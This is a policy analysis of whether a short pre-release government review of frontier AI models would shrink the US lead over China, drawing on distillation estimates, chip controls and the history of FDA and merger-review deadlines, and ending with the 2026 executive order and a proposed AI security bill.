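A reasonable central estimate of the release gap in late 2026 is seven months (about 210 days), with a range of four to nine months (120 to 270 days). The range covers the independent measurements and allows for the extra lag that builds up between Chinese releases. The low end fits short hacking tasks, and the high end fits broad tests that developers could not prepare for. Adding ChinaTalk's two months gives a capability gap of about nine months, with a range of six to 11 months.

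These ranges are judgments, not statistical intervals. The range for the capability gap is much less reliable because it depends on models that outsiders can't test. If the new American restrictions hold, both gaps are more likely to grow than shrink in the first half of 2027.

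## Whether weeks of delay would change the US–China lead

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he argued that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

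The arithmetic supports him. If the release gap is 210 days, a 30-day delay removes 14% of it, a 60-day delay 29% and a 90-day delay 43%. If the gap is only 120 days, the low end of the range, a 90-day delay removes 75% of it.

Subtracting the delay from the US lead assumes that Chinese developers carry on as before while American releases are delayed. It also measures the lead only by public release dates. A 30-day delay shortens the release gap by 30 days, but the developer can use the finished model in-house in the meantime, so the capability gap stays the same.

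### How much Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk estimates in its December analysis that Chinese models, now six or seven months behind American ones, would be 13 or 14 months behind without "drafting", its term for everything Chinese developers gain by following American developers.

The estimate relies mostly on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute puts the leading American developers' computing power at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Past improvements from added computing power suggest that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute then estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

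Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four is two doublings, which comes to 6.5 months.

The figure of 3.25 months is less certain than it looks. In August, the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* put the American advantage in computing power at about ten times and the lead at about eight months. It also cited an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead. The total would be 15 months from a tenfold advantage, which is about 3.3 doublings, or about 4.5 months per doubling. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would produce an 18-month lead before any copying.

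The calculation also compares groups of companies, but a single developer has to train each model. If four equally large Chinese developers pooled their chips, they would have four times the computing power of any one of them. They would gain 6.5 months under the Institute's rule, as much as distillation is thought to provide. This example is extreme, but a smaller merger could still matter more than a few weeks of testing.

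The evidence on distillation is limited. ChinaTalk calls it useful but scarce, and mentions experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek study in which a small model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. That is a big gain, but weak evidence of how much a very large model would improve at messier work by copying Claude.

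Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives 6.5 months, which is close to the measured release gap. This match doesn't confirm the estimate, because the measured gap also reflects published research, talent and stolen secrets. If distillation explained the whole difference, those other forms of drafting would add nothing, but ChinaTalk thinks they add something. ChinaTalk also believes the true gap is nine months, in which case all forms of drafting together shorten it by only about four months.

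Other estimates of how much distillation narrows the gap are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which means distillation removes a little under half of the lag Chinese developers would otherwise have. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected a lag of three to six months to grow to nine without it, which implies a reduction of between a third and two-thirds. Some of these numbers deserve caution, because the Institute favours tighter controls on China and American companies want help against copying.

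Sceptics think distillation matters less, though they seldom quantify its effect. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that it can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. According to VOA, Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains and credits a new architecture. The White House says Moonshot used data it had illicitly obtained from American laboratories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Both the architecture and the data may have helped.

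Dependence also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they are short of good data, while those inside big technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba had exchanged 151 million messages with its models, so the article's statement that Anthropic had not publicly caught the big companies distilling is out of date. ByteDance may be a better example, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead.

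The American lead is measured against the best Chinese model, whoever makes it. If ByteDance could keep improving its models while Moonshot waited for new American ones to copy, a release delay would slow China less than the average Chinese developer's dependence on American models suggests.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of copying explains China's steady lag better than independent innovation does. But under the Institute for Progress' rule, the lag would also stay steady if both countries' computing power grew at the same rate, so its steadiness alone is weak evidence of copying.

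### What has to wait for a release

A release delay affects distillation more directly than any other form of drafting, because Chinese developers can't query a model they have no access to. They can still query the previous American model, which is usually better than their own, so a 30-day delay limits distillation without stopping it.

Other forms of drafting depend less on the release. Laboratories can learn from an announcement alone that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. Several laboratories followed soon after OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason step by step. Within seven months, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Chinese developers knew about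 Claude Mythos from April, two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

Chinese laboratories also save money by waiting for specialised datasets and training environments to get cheaper. The sellers decide when to lower their prices, and a government review of a finished model needn't change that. Spies can steal a model before its release, so delaying the release wouldn't necessarily delay theft. The Institute for Progress thinks that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. A review could make theft easier if it gave more people copies of the model.

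### An illustrative example

Two quantities are enough to show how a delay can affect the two gaps differently. Let D be the delay in days and s the share of a follower's progress that depends on released models. If American releases all come D days later and American development continues as before, Chinese models come s × D days later. So:

new release gap = old release gap − (1 − s) × D

new capability gap = old capability gap + s × D

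The Institute for Progress' figures suggest a value for s. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind on their own, and distillation closes half of their gap to the best released American model. If American companies release every model immediately, Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind.

If American companies hold every model for a month, the best released model is a month old, and the distance to it is 12 months. Chinese developers recover six of those months, which leaves them six months behind the best released model and seven months behind the best American one. The one-month delay shortens the release gap and widens the capability gap by half a month each, so s is 0.5.

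The table starts from a release gap of 210 days and a capability gap of 270. Its figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Each cell gives the new release gap, then the new capability gap, in days.

| Delay | s = 0 (no dependence) | s = 0.5 | s = 1 (full dependence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 180 and 270 | 195 and 285 | 210 and 300 |
| 60 days | 150 and 270 | 180 and 300 | 210 and 330 |
| 90 days | 120 and 270 | 165 and 315 | 210 and 360 |

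A delay in American releases shrinks the release gap, unless Chinese developers depend entirely on those releases, in which case the gap stays the same. The capability gap widens if they depend on American releases at all, and otherwise stays the same. A delay would have to last 210 days to eliminate the release gap if s, the degree of dependence, is zero, and 420 days if s is 0.5.

ChinaTalk similarly concludes that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it. However, one of its illustrations overstates how much progress Chinese laboratories would lose. It supposes that distillation is worth about six months of progress to China and that American laboratories hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so it suggests the balance may not change much. With s at 0.5, losing those models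 would set them back by only about three months, and the release gap would fall from seven months to four.

The capability gap can shrink only if the review also slows American development. If it sets development back by x days, Chinese developers lose s × (D + x) days and the Americans lose x:

change in capability gap = s × (D + x) − x

With s at 0.5 and a 30-day delay, the gap shrinks once x exceeds 30 days. In the earlier example, each review stopped a tenth of the work on the next model, which set development back by three days. It would take ten such setbacks, or nearly three years of releases, to cancel the gain.

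A value of about 0.25 for s seems more realistic than 0.5 in late 2026, because some drafting doesn't depend on releases, the least dependent Chinese company may be the one in the lead, and American companies have recently made distillation harder. At that value, a 30-day delay would shorten the release gap by about 22 days and widen the capability gap by about eight. The value is a judgment, and the available research can't rule out a much higher or lower one.

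### Lost revenue and lost customers

A delay could also slow a developer's progress after the delay ends, because a developer that sells less may buy fewer chips. This concern deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier models.

Weeks of delay would probably have little effect on the US–China lead. If delays left American developers with 2% less computing power, the Institute for Progress' rule implies that they would lose about three days of their lead. A 10% loss would shorten it by about 15 days. Most of a delayed company's lost sales would go to another American company, which could buy the chips instead. Chips are scarce enough that Amazon doesn't expect to meet its customers' demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours.

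A better argument that delay matters is that customers may switch to Chinese models. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the US government's unpredictable approach to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was driving customers towards Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, customers used the top American and Chinese laboratories' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which raised the Chinese share of their combined use to 64%.

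The government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June, so the timing fits. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month, and Chinese models cost much less. Use of American models grew quickly too, which would be odd if customers were abandoning them. Usage on OpenRouter is also a poor guide to spending. Chinese companies built seven of the site's ten most-used models in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In mid-2025, though, providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on the site.

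Developers on such a marketplace can switch back easily when a better American model appears. A company that has adapted an open-weight model to its own work and trained its staff to use it is much less likely to do so. Repeated or unpredictable delays could therefore lose customers permanently, while a fixed wait of a few weeks gives them less reason to leave.

Wider use may also make Chinese models better. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how using AI across Chinese industry generates data that improves later models. It argues that this process depends less and less on advanced chips, so American export controls can't easily stop it.

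That is a real Chinese advantage, but an American release delay barely affects it. The data comes mainly from factories inside China, where developers have strong reasons to use Chinese models regardless of US policy. Abroad, a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers needn't send the model's developer any data. The Chinese government might also limit foreign adoption if it decides that its proposed export licences apply to published weights.

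### Soldiers, defenders and longer waits

Military users and cyber defenders would also lose time if a rule kept a model from everyone outside the developer. In August, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. On that estimate, the United States had about four months to strengthen its defences, and a 30-day wait for defenders would have used up a quarter of that time.

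This is a strong objection to a badly drafted rule, but early access for government agencies and selected defenders, like the access Anthropic gave its partners to Mythos Preview, would avoid most of the problem.

Opponents can also argue that a 30-day review would grow longer over time, citing how much longer drug development took after 1962. If the review grew to 180 days, the release gap would fall to 120 days with s at 0.5 and to 30 days with s at zero. Sacks would then be right to worry about every month. This risk is a good reason to set a maximum review length in the law, though Congress could later change that limit.

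A rule that covers internal use threatens the American lead more. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. His warning is about slowing development, not testing finished models. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, even under limits on computing power or automated research.

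### A lead near a threshold

A few weeks' delay could matter more if AI systems are about to take over AI research, because the first company to reach that point might then improve its models much faster than its rivals. The blogger scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that superhuman coders would be "a gigantic strategic advantage for whoever controls them" and that the US–China gap matters because it affects who controls the future.

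According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Suppose an American company reaches that point 270 days before any Chinese one and its progress then triples in speed. In those 270 days, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 810. If it lost 30 days of that lead, it would lose 90 days of progress at the old rate.

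But a review before public release wouldn't take away those 30 days. The company could start using the model for research on the day it was ready, while Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy it. The threshold argument is therefore a strong objection only to reviews that delay internal use. Theft also becomes more dangerous near the threshold, because a foreign government could use a stolen model to automate its own research.

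Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that there is any threshold to cross, arguing that AI has no clear finish line, that competitors will copy each advance, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But four years is much longer than a seven-month lead, and a country might do a lot in that time. The article also estimates that the gap has narrowed to two or three months, much less than most independent tests suggest.

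When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, nobody had a clear answer. Someone who thinks every month counts with a seven-month lead may well think the same with a 13-month lead. The claim that the lead is too small for testing is hard to assess unless the person making it can say what lead would be large enough.

### Chips, theft and distillation

Release timing is probably not the largest influence on the lead. China rents nearly a quarter of its computing power abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The Institute's rule of 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough idea of the effect of losing both sources.

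| Change | Rough effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| A 30-day release delay, with s between 0 and 0.5 | Release gap 15 to 30 days shorter; capability gap up to 15 days longer |
| Chinese developers lose all rented computing power abroad | About 40 days longer |
| They lose all smuggled chips as well | About 85 days longer in total |
| Distillation stops completely | Three to seven months longer |
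| A Chinese group steals the best American model | Shorter by up to the whole gap |

The chip figures describe eventual effects. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing power to rent in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Even so, Tencent's president has admitted that the new restrictions will slow the training of its models. Smaller companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have fewer backup sources of computing power.

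The distillation figure is also a maximum. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies. Safeguards can hide a model's reasoning more easily than the steps it takes when it edits code and runs tests, and Chinese developers can learn a lot from those steps.

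The safeguards may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. If its computing power fell by 7% as a result, it would lose about ten days under the Institute's rule. Anthropic apparently considers slowing its imitators worth more than that. An American company can therefore give up some sales and still increase the country's lead.

Blocking distillation weakens part of the case for release delays, because Chinese developers who can't copy new models lose little when those models are released later. In the example, s moves towards zero and a 30-day delay shortens the release gap by nearly 30 days. But if distillation stopped completely, Chinese models would be about 13 months behind, and 30 days is about 8% of that.

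Theft is harder to compare because it may never happen. If stealing a model would erase a capability gap of 270 days, each percentage point of risk reduces the expected gap by 2.7 days. Better security that lowered the risk by 11 percentage points would preserve about 30 days of the gap on average.

An opponent of testing can fairly reply that the United States should tighten chip controls, protect its models and also avoid the delay, because a small loss still matters when other factors affect the lead more. But those larger factors make it hard to believe that a 30-day review would decide who is ahead. The argument against delay also seems inconsistent with other positions held by some of its advocates. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he worked in the White House. He could still be right about testing, but chip sales to China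 could shrink the US lead more than a short review would.

### Rivals other than China

American firms below a rule's threshold could release models while larger companies waited. They might win some customers, but that wouldn't reduce the US lead over China. They could also help adoption of American models, because much of the competition with China is over small, cheap models that a rule for frontier models wouldn't cover. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware.

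Foreign companies that sell frontier models in the United States would face the same wait there as American ones, if the law covers them. They could launch earlier elsewhere, but so could American companies if the rule applied only to releases in the United States. If the rule applied to American companies' releases worldwide, a developer such as Mistral could gain up to 30 days on them in Europe, though it would need a competitive model ready to sell.

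## What fixed deadlines did in drug and merger review

A legal time limit is meant to keep a 30-day review from turning into a 180-day one. Congress has set such limits for drug reviews since 1938 and for merger reviews since 1976. Some of those reviews still took a year or more, because the number of days in the law mattered less than what happened when they ran out and who could restart the clock.

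### What happens when the deadline passes

A reviewer with no deadline loses little by asking one more question, even though the delay hurts the applicant. A deadline gives the reviewer a reason to ask fewer questions, but how strong that reason is depends on what happens if the review is late.

| If the reviewer is late | Example | What the reviewer is tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | An FDA review of a new drug today | Keep going, unless missing the target is embarrassing |
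| The reviewer loses money | Australia's drug regulator gives up a quarter of its evaluation fee after 255 working days | Finish on time, perhaps by doing less |
| The applicant may go ahead | A new drug under the 1938 Act, or most large mergers today | Find an objection before time runs out |
| The application counts as refused | An English builder may appeal as if the council had refused planning permission | Let difficult applications lapse |

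Lawyers use the term deemed approval for a rule that automatically approves an application if the office misses its deadline. The rule protects applicants from a slow or understaffed office but exposes everyone else to products that nobody has finished checking. Deemed refusal, which treats a missed deadline as a rejection, protects the public but lets an office reject an application by ignoring it.

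### Sixty days under the 1938 Act

American drug law began with deemed approval. Under the 1938 Act, an application to sell a new drug took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the government postponed the date in writing, to no more than 180 days after filing, or refused the application after offering the company a hearing.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960 and received the application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill, about a month later. Her supervisors thought it would be an easy case for a newcomer. In her recollections, published by the FDA, she describes a reminder that circulated on the 59th day of every application, in case a reviewer was "asleep at the switch". She understood that the 60-day deadline had once passed by accident.

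Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found faults in the application. The company, Merrell, had made mistakes in translating the German chemistry. It was unclear how well people absorbed the drug. Many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports read more like testimonials than scientific studies. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and when the company sent more material, reviewers found more gaps. Each new submission gave them another 60 days. This happened several times, according to an FDA historian quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

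In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage on thalidomide. She asked Merrell for proof that the drug was safe, and then for evidence about its use in pregnancy, because a drug that harmed an adult's nerves in a few months might harm a fetus too. Merrell pressed for approval in time for Christmas, its best season for sedatives. On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug over possible birth defects. It withdrew its own application in March 1962, about 18 months after filing.

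A strict 60-day rule would have put thalidomide on sale in November 1960. Even the longest postponement the Act allowed would have ended in March 1961, almost nine months before news of the birth defects came from Germany. The FDA could have refused the application, but it would have had to offer a hearing and justify the refusal before anyone there knew about the defects. Kelsey herself was surprised by the news. Her questions were good, but they kept the drug off the market mainly because she could keep asking them until evidence arrived from abroad.

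Reviewers needed a reason to restart the clock. Kelsey says they had to specify what was missing, and that holding an objection back until the last day "was not sporting". The clock covered only sales, and Merrell had meanwhile given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for trials. The FDA later learned of about 17 affected births in the United States. In about half of those cases, the mother had obtained the drug overseas.

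The Drug Amendments of 1962 ended deemed approval. The law still gave the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if the agency missed that deadline, the drug stayed off the market. A company offered a hearing had up to 30 days to request it, and the FDA had up to 90 more to begin it, so a hearing could start 300 days after filing even if everyone met their deadlines.

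### Fees, staff and goals

By 1992 the FDA had a large backlog of applications, and Congress was worried about patients waiting for treatments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The act let the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund reviews, and in return the agency accepted performance goals. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months. For priority applications, which are for drugs that promise a significant advance, the goal is 90% within six months.

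KFF Health News notes that no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines. A company whose review runs late gets neither automatic approval nor a refund. But the fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA would put a large part of its budget at risk if it kept missing the deadlines.

GAO, Congress' auditor, examined the first decade in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). Fees paid for 7% of drug-review spending in 1993 and nearly half in 2001. The review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300. Over the same years, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. But the median for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20.

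Approval times were already falling before the fees. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to about 20.4 in 2002. They fell to 14.2 instead, so about six of the ten months saved can be credited to the law, mostly in its first five years.

It is harder to tell whether the extra staff or the deadlines shortened approval times, since both arrived together. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) describes a study that compared approval times with the number of reviewers for 843 drugs submitted between 1977 and 2000. HBW Insight's *Rx Withdrawals* summarises a Health Affairs study as finding that approval times depended on how much money the FDA had, not on where it came from. That suggests Congress could have achieved much of the speedup by funding the FDA through ordinary taxes, without negotiating deadlines. But Congress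 had not been offering the money, and companies might not have agreed to pay fees without a promise of faster reviews.

GAO reported that the goals added to FDA reviewers' workload and might be reducing their training and increasing turnover. Work the fees didn't cover, such as regulating food and medical devices, also got a smaller share of the agency's budget.

GAO also found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 5.34% of the drugs approved from 1997 to 2000, against 1.56% of those approved from 1993 to 1996. The FDA reasonably objected that there were too few withdrawals to show a trend. The percentages fit seven withdrawals among 131 drugs and two among 128, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven nearly a fifth of the time. The rate rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after.

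### Was the speed worth it?

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the fee law were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies combined. Their earlier working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimated that faster reviews saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life lost, based on the drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons.

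The margin between the benefits of faster reviews and their safety costs appears smaller in dollars. Philipson and Sun put the largest plausible safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The top of that range exceeds the low end of the 2008 estimate of benefits, $14 billion, but most combinations of the figures still favour the faster reviews.

Critics say the 56,000 figure relies on the wrong data and badly understates the harm from withdrawn drugs, particularly Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had led to between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each case took only one year of life, the loss from Vioxx alone would exceed the supposed maximum for all withdrawn drugs.

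The fee law is to blame for all the harm from Vioxx only if a slower review would have caught the problem. If reviewers would have approved the drug anyway six months later, the law caused only the harm from those six months. The estimates consistently show that faster review benefited patients greatly, but they can't establish how much it reduced safety.

### Approvals in the last two months

In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn showed that the fee law had bunched drug approvals into the final two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8. They were also more likely to get a severe new warning on the label.

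FDA officials wrote to the journal that the study had used wrong dates for some of the drugs, and that the link to safety problems was not statistically significant once the officials corrected the dates. The researchers repeated their analysis with corrected data and still found more safety problems among approvals made just before the deadline. This supports the basic claim, but the original odds are not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

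The comparison group included drugs the FDA approved after the deadline, which were presumably hard cases too. This weakens the objection that risky drugs might cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed, because hard decisions take longer. However, many of the later approvals came after the company had supplied more data, which is one way extra time helps reviewers.

Later research mostly supports the idea that calendar dates affect the quality of decisions. Carpenter and three co-authors reported in 2012 that approvals just before the deadline led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts, and that deadlines seemed to cut short the discussion late in a review. In 2021 Cohen, Gurun and Li found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved then had more serious side effects. No law set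 those dates, so even an informal target can have this effect.

However, Grabowski and Wang found in 2008 that faster reviews were not associated with more serious side effects once they accounted for how widely people used each drug. Both findings could be right. A quick review does no harm if it is quick because the drug is straightforward or there are plenty of staff, but it is dangerous to finish a difficult review because the deadline has arrived.

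Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn proposed "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. They thought this would keep reviews efficient without the added risk.

### How a short clock becomes a long one

For drugs with new active ingredients, the FDA adds a two-month filing period to its review goals, which makes the real target 12 months rather than ten for a standard review and eight months for a priority one, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. A major amendment to the application can add three months. If the FDA turns the drug down and the company resubmits with substantial new data, another six-month review period begins.

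Suppose a standard review takes 12 months plus a three-month extension and ends in rejection. The company spends six months on new data, and the second review takes another six. The drug reaches the market 27 months after the first application, even though the FDA has met all its goals. Many applications aren't approved in the first round. The FDA reports that among applications filed in the 2023 fiscal year, the first round of review ended in approval for 77% of priority applications and 56% of standard ones.

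Under a deemed-approval rule, a company that wants to test a new drug on human volunteers for the first time sends its plans to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An objection, called a clinical hold, has no time limit. Allowing trials to start by default is appropriate because early trials involve few people and the FDA can stop one at any point.

Large mergers follow a similar pattern. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, the companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may complete the deal. Officials can end the wait early. They can also extend it by issuing a "second request" for documents and data, in which case the wait lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. If the companies need six months to comply, the 30-day wait becomes about 240 days.

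Only about one notified deal in 50 gets a second request, so most companies wait a month or less. For the rest, the average serious investigation has lasted nearly a year, according to counts by the law firm Dechert. Companies often lengthen the wait themselves by promising not to close while talks continue. They may also withdraw the notice and file it again, which gives officials a second 30 days and sometimes avoids a second request. If the government still wants to stop the deal when time runs out, it has to persuade a court.

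The committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks has 45 days for a first review, 45 for an investigation and, in unusual cases, 15 more. The president then has 15 days to decide, which brings the total to 120 days. When Nippon Steel of Japan tried to buy U.S. Steel, the committee let the companies withdraw and refile their notice in September 2024, which restarted the deadlines and pushed the decision past the presidential election. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, more than a year after the companies announced it.

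| Review | Time limit | If officials stay silent | What made it longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, 1938 Act | 60 days | Sales could begin | "Incomplete" letters; about 18 months for thalidomide |
| New drug today, standard | 12 months with filing time | The company waits | Amendments and resubmissions; some approvals take years |
| First trial in people | 30 days | The trial may begin | A clinical hold of any length |
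| Large merger | 30 days | The deal may close | A second request; nearly a year on average |
| Foreign investment | 120 days at most | The deal can normally go ahead | Withdrawal and refiling |

Withdrawing and refiling is formally voluntary, but companies agree to it because the official could refuse approval instead. An applicant with a strong case may still prefer the extra month to a refusal, but it can learn little from a published limit about how long it will wait if officials have doubts.

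### Capacity and the choice of default

A deadline doesn't give reviewers more hours. Suppose an office can complete one review a week and has four weeks for each application. If four applications arrive on the same day, it finishes them all on time. If six arrive, two are unfinished at the deadline. If missing the deadline has no legal effect, those two applicants wait another week or two. If it counts as approval, both products go on sale unchecked. If it counts as refusal, both applicants are turned down through no fault of their own. With 50% more reviewers, the office would finish all six on time.

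Thousands of staff left the FDA in 2025, yet reviewers met nearly all their commitments on the 53 novel drugs they approved that year, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) also reports that the agency met nearly all its goals for novel products. Across all types of application, the FDA met eight of its ten review goals in fiscal year 2025, after meeting all ten the year before.

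The staff may still have been needed. A count of approved drugs leaves out applications that are still waiting, and reviewers under pressure can meet a deadline by looking less closely. Goals measured only in days reward an office for speed, which is easier to measure than thoroughness. If reviews did become less thorough, the evidence would be safety problems several years from now.

Some of the last-minute pressure is avoidable. Halfway through its review of a novel drug, the FDA now tells the company about any serious problems it has found, which gives the company months to respond instead of days. A smaller office could do the same by listing its objections at the midpoint and reserving the rest of the review for answers.

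It is harder to decide when reviewers may stop the clock. Applicants can't plan around a deadline that reviewers can pause whenever they like, but if reviewers can never pause it, a company gains by submitting a poor application and waiting, as Merrell might have done in 1960. A reasonable compromise is to allow one extension of fixed length, for a stated reason, and to stop the clock only while the reviewer is waiting for something specific from the applicant. Even under that rule, the deadline would probably have passed before the news about thalidomide arrived. To keep the drug off the market, the FDA would have had to refuse it because its maker had not shown it to be safe.

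## Fixed review windows proposed for frontier AI

In May 2026, the dispute over federal AI testing was about how long the government could have access to a frontier model before release. A draft executive order would have allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14. Trump called off that order and on June 2 signed Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days.

Companies fought over the length of a review they were free to refuse because the length set in a presidential order influences what officials ask for. A company that offered two weeks under a 90-day order would have looked uncooperative. The cut to 30 days also probably rules out the broader evaluations that officials had planned under the May draft.

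### The 30 days in the June order

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get it early.

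The review window therefore ends at the partner release, and the public release may come later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone 13 days after its partners got it, so a full 30-day review would have begun 43 days before the general release. If a developer already planned a preview, the review mainly delays the partners, who may include the cyber defenders who need the model most urgently.

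The order also limits the government's access to 30 days. A developer could offer five days and still be within the order. If officials need 35 days, the order doesn't stop the developer from going ahead on day 30. But if officials press the developer to wait longer, it has no remedy under the order, because section 5 creates no rights enforceable against the government.

A developer might have to wait before the 30 days start, because the order sets no time limit for deciding which models the framework covers. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development, which should avoid most of the delay. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking would fall outside the framework even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

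Section 3(c) of the order provides only that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the White House AI executive order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify risks. Rep. Josh Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction, but complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

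### The unpublished framework

Officials had until August 1 to design the framework. They finalised it in August but had not published it by September. Developers that take part presumably know the terms, but their customers and smaller competitors can't check whether the framework keeps the 30-day limit, when the review period starts or what happens if a review runs over. This matters because a fixed window is useful largely for planning.

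It is unclear whether any developer has used the framework. Sol's preview began in June, too early to count. In September, the White House asked to test new models before Britain's institute did, which suggests that American officials were testing some models by then. But they could have done so under the older agreements with CAISI.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer's own bill would make reviews compulsory. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it. The NSA would check whether the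 model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

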